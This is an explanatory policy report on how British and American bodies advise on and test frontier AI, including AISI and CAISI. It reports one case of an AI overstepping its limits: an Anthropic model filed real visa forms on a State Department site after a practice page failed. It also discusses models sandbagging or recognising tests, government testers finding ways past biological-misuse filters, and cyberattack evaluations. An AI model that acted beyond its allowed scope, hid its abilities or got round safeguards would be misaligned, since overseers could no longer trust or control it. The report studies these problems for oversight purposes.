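In *A World at Risk*, published in September 2019, the board warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It asked heads of government to pay for preparedness and appoint senior coordinators, and wanted to see progress by September 2020. Doctors in Wuhan saw the first known Covid-19 patients in December 2019.

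Nobody has shown that the report led any government to change its plans in those three months. That was too short a time to build laboratories or stockpiles, so judging the board on this alone would be unfair. But governments had already had years to act on similar advice. The board had reviewed earlier panels' recommendations, including those made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had carried out many of them badly or not at all.

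Recent experience seems to have been more persuasive. South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015 and then changed its laws so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. By late February 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day, while the United States was still struggling to produce a reliable test.

The board kept publishing after Covid-19 arrived, asking for more money for preparedness and a stronger international agreement. Governments later partly met both requests. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022, and the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, leaving the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to later talks. By then many others had made the same requests, and millions of people had died, so the board can claim little of the credit.

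### How AI differs

AI changes faster than most of these bodies worked. The 9/11 Commission took 20 months, and the IPCC's latest full assessment took more than seven years. In the 18 months that a long OTA study needed, an AI company can release several generations of models. OTA's lie detector study took only nine months, but it dealt with a technology that had changed little in decades. An adviser on AI would have to publish short findings often and correct them as models change. That favours a permanent staff who can test models themselves. OTA could not have run such tests, because its founding law barred it from running laboratories.

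Private companies also hold far more of the important evidence on AI than on the subjects these earlier bodies studied. IPCC authors can rely on published research, and independent scientists can measure ocean temperatures without a company's permission. OTA had a legal right to information from federal agencies, which ran or paid for many of the programmes it studied. AI companies may keep their most capable models internal for months. An AI panel that reviewed published papers could therefore miss a dangerous new ability even if it worked as carefully as the IPCC.

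Finally, there has been no AI catastrophe to point to. The 9/11 Commission could point to an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, and the pandemic board could cite the influenza of 1918. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 prompted bills and hearings, but it killed nobody, and sceptics can still treat the larger danger as speculation. The Solarium commission is somewhat encouraging because it got many proposals into law without a catastrophe. However, both parties already recognised the threat it worked on, and most of its proposals did not require a powerful industry to stop anything.

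If politicians will accept costly limits on AI only after a disaster, an advisory body can still prepare for that moment, as the Hart–Rudman Commission did. It could draft emergency powers, decide which agency would use them, and rehearse their use with AI companies. This would help little if the first disaster were existential, because nobody would be able to enact those powers.

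## What has the UK's AI Security Institute changed?

AISI has clearly changed the safeguards on some AI models, as the companies that built them have said. Its effect on the British government is harder to establish. Prime Minister Burnham has moved AISI closer to his own office and repeated its warnings in public, but his government has not required any company to let AISI test a model.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

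In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team meant to bring AI experts into the civil service, and technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair. That November Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a standing institute. The OECD calls it the first government-backed body of its kind and the model for the institutes other countries then founded. Several leading AI companies agreed at the summit that governments should be able to test new models before release. This political commitment carried no penalty for breaking it, and the institute still depends on the companies' goodwill.

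The Labour government announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025, though the OECD dates the change to January. The OECD describes the new mandate as broader because it added AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses to the original work on safety. The mandate was narrower in one respect, since ministers said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its work on biological weapons and loss of control continued.

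By 2025 AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, several times its American counterpart's. Its present funding is less clear. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the 2026 Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will presumably receive only part of this, but Downing Street gave no breakdown.

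AISI has also moved to a different department. On his first full day in office, in July 2026, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI had been part of since its foundation. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explains that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce there to run the government's overall strategy on AI. In late November, the footer of AISI's website still named the abolished department.

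The reorganisation drew criticism. In *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions* (Wilson, 2026), a newspaper columnist objected that Burnham had spread AI across four departments. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth, by then AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". Raconteur also cites an Institute for Government estimate that setting up a new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity.

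Hogarth's worry is serious because AISI depends on perhaps a hundred specialists, many of whom could earn much more at an AI company. However, although Burnham split up most of the old ministry's work, he moved AISI as a unit, so its testers at least kept their colleagues. The move also brought them closer to the person they most needed to persuade. Burnham did not need a vote in Parliament for any of this, and a later prime minister could close AISI just as easily because no statute establishes it.

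### One test from start to finish

AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. They published more about this test than about most others, so it illustrates the method well.

In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed that their institutes would work together, and in August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to major new models. OpenAI then gave both institutes access to o1 for a limited period before its launch.

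The testers then divided their work into cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development. They gave older models the same tasks, because a high score for o1 would mean little if the older models matched it. In one exercise, the American team used 40 publicly available hacking challenges. o1 solved 18 of them (45 per cent), and the best older model solved 14 (35 per cent). o1 solved three challenges that none of the older models had solved, all in cryptography. Most of its other results were close to theirs. AISI ran separate tests that included private tasks, since developers can train a model on any public question.

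OpenAI saw the findings before it released o1 on 5 December, so it could have acted on them. The institutes did not publish their report until 18 December, too late for anyone outside to press OpenAI to act before the release.

The testers had only a short time with o1, and they cautioned that more time and better supporting software might have revealed greater capabilities. Such results are a lower bound on what a model can do. The institutes did not rule on whether o1 was safe to release. They had no authority to do so and no agreed standard to apply. Neither they nor OpenAI reported any change to o1 as a result of the tests.

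A month earlier the two institutes had published a similar report on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released four weeks before the report. They found that publicly known methods got round its safeguards in most cases, as they did with other companies' models. The partnership has continued through two changes to the American institute's name, and in October 2026 AISI still described that institute as a partner.

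### What AISI found in 2026

AISI's most striking findings of 2026 show how quickly AI models are getting better at cyberattacks. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, then look for the longest tasks a model can complete without help. They first found that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models included, their estimate of the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

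The difference between those two rates compounds quickly. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take an expert one hour. If that length doubles every eight months, models will manage tasks of about 2 hours 50 minutes after one year (2 to the power of 12/8) and 8 hours after two. If it doubles every five months, they will manage about 5 hours 15 minutes after one year (2 to the power of 12/5) and nearly 28 hours after two. An official who planned on the older estimate would be preparing for much weaker attackers than the newer one implies.

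In an April 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a simulated company network that AISI had built. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

AISI cautioned that the result did not show that Mythos could take over a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The trend has a similar weakness, since a list of timed tasks leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard, such as working out which of a company's thousand computers matters. But many real networks are badly defended, and attackers can try as often as they like.

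Models' growing ability to recognise tests could make any of these numbers misleading. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, places AISI among the arrangements most exposed to this problem because it examines the most capable systems. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records would not solve it. That seems too pessimistic about cyber tests, since a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can. A model could still hide an ability by failing on purpose, and tests of how it behaves unobserved are much easier to cheat on.

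In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also raised a problem with the institute's main activity, testing models before release. According to the paper, risks were emerging earlier, during AI development. A test shortly before release comes too late if the company has already been using the model internally for months.

### What companies changed

AISI has had its clearest effect on safeguards, the filters and training meant to stop a model from helping with something dangerous. Its staff try to get past them and tell the model's developer how they did it.

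In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of this work. Testers from AISI and the American institute had examined the filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping with biological weapons, in some cases before the filters were in use. They found several ways through. One was general enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of blocking only that method. OpenAI published a similar account the same month. AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI said some of these had led it to change its software, its enforcement of its rules or the training of its filters.

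Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which benefit from looking well tested. But the companies were also admitting that government testers had beaten safeguards built for the most dangerous requests, which is a reason to believe them. The claims also do well on the four tests for a single decision. The reports came first, the repairs dealt with the specific faults in them, and the people who made the repairs credit the testers. The companies' own staff might have found the same faults eventually, but a terrorist could have found them first. It is harder to divide the credit between the two governments, because Anthropic mostly described both institutes' findings together.

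AISI's figures are consistent with better safeguards, although it has broken through those of every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's protections against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for the second. AISI's work and the companies' own research may each account for some of that improvement. Safeguards that take experts seven hours to break would still not stop a determined group.

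These are all changes to safeguards. No company appears to have said publicly that it cancelled or postponed a release because of something AISI found. A company might have done so quietly, but AISI's advocates cannot claim that as an achievement.

AISI has also influenced how others test AI models. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its evaluation software, for anyone to use free. METR, an independent American organisation known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete, moved its tests to Inspect for the new version of those measurements, published in January 2026. This evidence of AISI's influence comes from a user rather than from AISI itself. Shared software makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test and find its mistakes. Inspect also does not depend on an AI developer's goodwill, and people could keep using it if a future government closed AISI.

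### AISI's access to ministers

Much of AISI's influence on the government has come through people who work for both. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She could tell the prime minister what AISI's testers had found without writing a report. She then gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

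This arrangement makes it quick to pass on a warning but hard for outsiders to trace the warning's effect. As the prime minister's adviser, Leung worked on both economic growth and national security, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for setting up "AI Growth Zones" and securing an AI deal with Ukraine. An adviser with both responsibilities can weigh safety against growth in private, before ministers or the public hear the case for either.

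The decisions that followed AISI's findings were mostly modest. After the Mythos test in April, two ministers wrote to business leaders about AI cyber threats. On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later AISI said it would help by working with frontier developers on good practice that might later inform formal standards, but that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for them.

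### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, then wrote directly to Burnham. Henry de Zoete knew how Downing Street worked because he had advised Sunak on AI. Their four-page letter went well beyond AISI's own test results. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, they drew on three years of research and on figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, and warned that using AI to build AI could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027.

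The most important evidence came from inside the companies. In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90 per cent of the company's research work. At OpenAI the average researcher oversaw AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, about twelve times as much as at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

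None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Six days' worth of code from an agent may contain only a day's worth of useful work, and OpenAI pays less than its customers do to run its own models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, makes clear that people still decide what to investigate and which results to believe. But the speed of the change is hard to dismiss, even if the companies' figures are only roughly right.

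The argument about danger applies even without full recursive self-improvement. If AI agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. Any faults those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Because companies use their best models internally for months before release, governments may learn about the problem late or not at all. According to The Straits Times, the directors added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

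The directors acknowledged that progress could slow because of shortages of computing power or training data, or because models had difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that much of their evidence consisted of the developers' own internal estimates. AISI depended on the companies' cooperation to write this letter and could not fully check what they had told it.

On Monday 30 November, Burnham appeared before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. He read out the letter's conclusion and warned of a "dangerous tipping point". His office published the letter that afternoon. He also announced his AI Cabinet Committee and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027.

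Burnham wants the G20's leaders to agree to a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

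The leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK. AISI's directors have said that progress could accelerate in 2027, and most of that year will have passed before anyone signs. Burnham told the committee that the world could not wait that long to act, but he announced no obligation on developers that would apply sooner.

### Did the letter change policy?

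The letter is the strongest case for AISI's influence on government. The four tests make the case look weaker, though far from empty.

The letter came only a day before the announcements, which included a cabinet committee and a year of diplomacy, so much of the work on them had probably started earlier. Burnham had already made the commitment to standards in September. According to 10 Downing Street, he had also been talking to AISI in the days before the letter, and those conversations may have mattered more than the letter itself. The letter may have been partly a way of telling the public what he already knew.

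The letter matches some of what Burnham did. He adopted AISI's conclusion almost word for word, and two of his guardrails deal with a problem the directors raised, that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own safety limits. But openness and independent checks are common proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for testing, auditing and independent evaluators in an essay the same month. Inc. Russia's summary of the letter mentions planned voluntary standards but not a cabinet committee or a G20 agreement, so it gives no distinctive detail that would tie those decisions to AISI.

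Burnham openly credits the letter, which is some evidence that it influenced him. But he also had a reason to credit it, because an ambitious plan looks less political when it seems to come from scientists. His office gives AISI only part of the credit, saying that he reached his view from talking to AISI and to the leaders of AI companies.

The fourth test is whether something else could explain the decisions, and other events that week might. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline. Burnham thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was continuing and nobody had established who was responsible. He said Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the date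 on the letter, he phoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask how worried they were. The table compares these possible causes with what he announced.

| What Burnham announced or said | Evidence of AISI's influence | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| AI that builds AI is a "tipping point" | Strong: he quoted its conclusion | Calls with Amodei and Hassabis |
| New international standards | Strong, but from before the letter: AISI described its part in October | His commitment at the UN in September |
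| "Manchester Compact" | Moderate: some guardrails match its concerns | Britain's turn to lead the G20; similar proposals from Amodei |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Weak: only the timing | The attack on DWP; his decision in July to run AI policy from the centre |
| Review of all departments' cyber defences | None visible | The attack on DWP |

*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), published two days after the speech, links it to both events. It describes Burnham's warning as coming "in the wake of" the attack and his commitment to safeguards as following the letter.

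The first row of the table is the most interesting. Burnham talked about hackers, as a politician naturally would when the benefits system had just gone offline, but he gave more prominence to AI systems that could design their successors. The attack cannot explain that emphasis. AISI's influence could, and so could that of Amodei and Hassabis, whose companies build the systems in question. The public evidence is not enough to separate the two explanations, particularly as AISI's figures came partly from Anthropic.

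AISI very probably had conceptual influence, because it helped change a prime minister's view of the problem. It plausibly had instrumental influence on the standards, but any other instrumental influence is unproven. The cabinet committee's first decisions will be better evidence of AISI's influence than the committee's creation, especially if the committee does something AISI asked for that the companies did not want.

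The first steps after the speech mostly concerned cyberattacks. Barker reports that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan a week later.

### Access without a law

AISI still tests only what companies choose to show it, so it could do nothing when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Burnham responded in November by asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

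Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a condition would work best for models that companies want to sell in Britain. It would be harder to apply to the models that most worried AISI's directors, which a Californian company may use only in its own laboratory. Parliament could require any company that sells a model in Britain to report on its unreleased ones, but a company might then choose not to sell there.

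A legal right of access would also change AISI's relationship with the companies whose models it tests. For some tests, OpenAI and Anthropic gave it early versions of their safeguards and information about how these worked. With such a right in place, a company's lawyers might advise it to hand over only what the law required. That drawback has to be weighed against the risk that voluntary cooperation will fail for the model that matters most.

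Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for legislation, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate requirements. More than two years later, it has not introduced a bill.

The law Burnham did promise in November, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, regulates the likely victims of an attack. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, and require the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not give AISI access to any models. It also does not yet cover government services like the ones that had just gone offline, though ministers plan an amendment committing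 them to review whether it should.

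## What has become of the American advisory bodies on AI?

Most American advisory bodies on AI have closed or lost much of their independence. The two that most clearly shaped laws were temporary. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence helped persuade Congress to spend more on AI and computer chips, and a working group in California helped produce a state law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. CAISI, the federal centre that tests models, still exists, but it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

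### A commission that sped AI up

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defence act of August 2018 to examine how the United States could advance AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, whose 15 members included senior executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission published a 756-page final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

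They had been sending Congress draft proposals since 2020, and some were already law when the final report came out. The table shows what happened to six of their ideas.

| Recommendation | What the government did | Likely effect on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raise federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Congress never came close | Would have sped up AI |
| Give academic researchers shared computers and data | Congress ordered a plan in the defence act for 2021; a pilot opened in January 2024 | Speeds up AI, but also helps safety researchers |
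| Spend about $35 billion on American chipmaking, with a 40 per cent tax credit | The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories and a 25 per cent credit | Speeds up AI |
| Agree with Japan and the Netherlands to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China | All three tightened their controls in 2022 and 2023 | Slows China, not American companies |
| State publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons | The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review committed to keeping a human "in the loop" | Reduces a catastrophic risk |
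| Found a university to train digital experts for government | Nothing | Would have helped government use and oversee AI |

The commission shares the credit for most of this. Senators had introduced a bill to subsidise chip factories nine months before the final report, and the chip shortage during the pandemic gave Congress its own strong reason to support them. The export controls are better evidence of influence because the commissioners had named both the countries and the types of machine. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, also joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, where he could advocate for the commission's ideas.

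The commission did well if judged by how many of its recommendations were adopted, but most of what it achieved made AI advance faster, as Congress had asked. Cheaper chips and better-equipped researchers speed the development of dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. The commissioners devoted a chapter to testing and reliability, and they gave advice on nuclear weapons, which could kill hundreds of millions of people, but neither was their main subject.

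Schmidt and his colleagues on the commission thought American leadership was a form of protection, because a country that falls behind cannot set the rules. That argument is reasonable if the leader uses some of its lead to be careful. Otherwise, the race leaves everyone less time to find out whether the models are safe. The commission proposed nothing that would have required an American company to slow down.

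### The law that ordered an assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of another defence act, dealt much more directly with extinction. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored it. It required the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. The assessment had to cover pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from emerging technologies.

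The act created no new office, and the department gave most of the work to RAND. Henry Willis and colleagues there published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the act's deadline. They concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the coming decade, mainly because of human activity rather than volcanoes or asteroids. They treated AI largely as something that could make other disasters, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, more likely or more severe.

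After the assessment, the department was supposed to write a plan, test it in an exercise and send Congress recommendations. If the department has done any of this for an AI disaster, it has published very little about the work. The timing was bad, since a new president took office less than three months after the RAND study appeared and soon talked of abolishing FEMA.

Even if FEMA had carried out the act conscientiously, this might not have done much to reduce the risk from AI. The plan that the act requires is mostly about supplying people with food, water and shelter after a catastrophe, which would be valuable in a nuclear winter but would do little to stop an AI system that had escaped human control. The act also requires a new assessment only every ten years. That is frequent enough for supervolcanoes, but an assessment of AI from 2024 is already badly out of date.

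Still, the act put the term "existential risk" into American law and required a named official to study such risk. A future secretary could use the act to commission a new study of AI without new permission from Congress.

### The board that lasted nine months

The same department briefly had an advisory body for AI alone. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, and in April 2024 the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, appointed 22 members. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, as well as academics, civil rights leaders, a governor and a mayor. They were to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports.

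In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework that it had developed with the board. It divided responsibility among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers, for example, were to test their models for dangerous abilities, and operators were to keep people involved in important decisions.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board had existed for about nine months, and its framework for two. No company had time to show that it behaved differently because of the framework, so nobody can say whether the advice was useful in practice.

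One memo was enough to dismiss the board because no statute protected it. The department's other work on the subject falls under the catastrophic risk act, which is still law and can't be repealed by memo. Yet the act's requirements seem to have had little more effect than the board's framework.

### From safety institute to CAISI

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute for 2024, and it still receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If one tester costs a hypothetical $250,000 a year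 with overheads, that would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computers.

The institute depended on voluntary agreements with developers from the start. According to longform.social, it signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements to their models. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reports that the three companies were added in May 2026. So access grew under a president who had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI.

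The Trump administration changed the institute's mission more than its methods. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI would concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and help resist burdensome foreign rules on American companies. Like the British government that February, Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name but kept the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk.

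CAISI's study of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows both sides of the new mission. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The finding was useful, particularly because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and nobody can recall them. It was also convenient for an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI. CAISI needed to be equally frank about American models for people to trust it.

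CAISI did some of that work in private. Its testers, working with AISI, found weaknesses that led Anthropic to redesign part of its filters against biological weapons. This remains the best public evidence that CAISI has reduced a risk.

The centre's position deteriorated in 2026. The White House removed its new director in April, his replacement resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. CAISI stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, though OpenAI also benefits if one federal centre tests its models instead of fifty states.

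CAISI got its present name after Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worried that political staff would soften findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that a centre closer to the president might get more attention and perhaps more money.

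Burnham's decision to bring AISI into the Cabinet Office suggests that being close to power can help testers. But AISI kept its leaders and continued to publish, and Burnham himself released its most alarming letter. CAISI has moved closer to the White House without a permanent head and without publishing. Its staff may be giving excellent advice, but outsiders cannot check it.

### A secret review

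The government decided in 2026 to examine frontier models more systematically, and gave the leading role to an intelligence agency instead of CAISI. Trump withdrew one version of the plan over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). He signed another version on 2 June.

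The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a review in several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials.
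4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that, for instance, companies that run critical infrastructure can fix their weaknesses early.

Steps two, four and five depend on the developer's consent, and the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

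The order does not mention CAISI. It requires agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the reviews to build on CAISI's existing tests. Those tests also cover biology and chemistry, so CAISI's own agreements with developers are still wider in scope. There is a good case for putting the NSA in charge of a hacking test, because it has more expertise and secret information than CAISI could buy with $10 million, but the NSA is also one of the most secretive parts of the American government.

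Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with those companies, Microsoft and others. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public and much of the industry do not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Not knowing puts smaller developers at a disadvantage.

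Some of the secrecy is sensible, since a published hacking test could show attackers which weaknesses worry officials. Keeping the general rules secret is harder to justify. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has broken a commitment unless they know what it was. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also helped shape the text, and while it is secret the public cannot tell whether officials gave way on anything important.

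### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after he met the heads of the largest AI companies. It is the most senior American body so far to take up the subject. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times, its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, are outside participants.

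Nobody on this list has spent a career testing AI models, so the task force needs technical advice from elsewhere. CAISI would be an obvious source if it had enough people. Instead, at its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". If "model control" includes loss of control, the report's scope will cover all the main routes to catastrophe.

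Several of the science advisers have a large financial interest in what they conclude about AI risk. TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team* lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among them, with Sacks as a co-chair. They know the industry very well, but limits on training runs would reduce demand for Huang's and Su's chips and restrict Zuckerberg's models. Because limits would go against their interests, people should take it seriously if they recommend them, but a report that finds little to worry about will not persuade anyone who was already worried.

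The task force adopted its charter at the same meeting and has 120 days to report to the president. If the 120 days run from 15 October, the report is due on 12 February 2027. The charter reportedly covers dangers to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. The task force is also meant to advise on standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the effects of too much regulation. A real change could come from its advice on whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards.

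An Anthropic test had already raised that question. The company was checking whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

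Clayton and his vice chairs responded that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They put Michael in charge of a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents while a model is in training. The White House says the attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. A company that fails to report a problem would therefore break no new rule, though Ferguson's commission can already act against companies that deceive the public.

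The task force's leaders have hinted at what they will propose. Kupor wants outside auditors to report to company boards, with officials able to check the results, according to MeriTalk. He said the government was not "just going to sit around" waiting for companies to vouch for themselves. He also opposed a broad slowdown because rival countries would carry on. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission manage risk. Both regulators have strong legal powers, so if he means the comparison seriously, the task force will have to ask Congress for a law.

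Democrats have doubts about the task force. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's point is the stronger one, because the next president can drop the task force's conclusions. Gottheimer's question will be easier to answer in February, when anyone can check whether the proposals include something an AI company would not want.

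Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that appointing intelligence and defence officials turns AI safety into a matter of secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. For someone mainly concerned with catastrophe, security officials are not a bad choice, because they are used to planning for unlikely disasters. But the secrecy is still a problem, because if Clayton tells Trump in private that a model is too dangerous to release and Trump disagrees, nobody else may hear about it.

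### After the midterm elections

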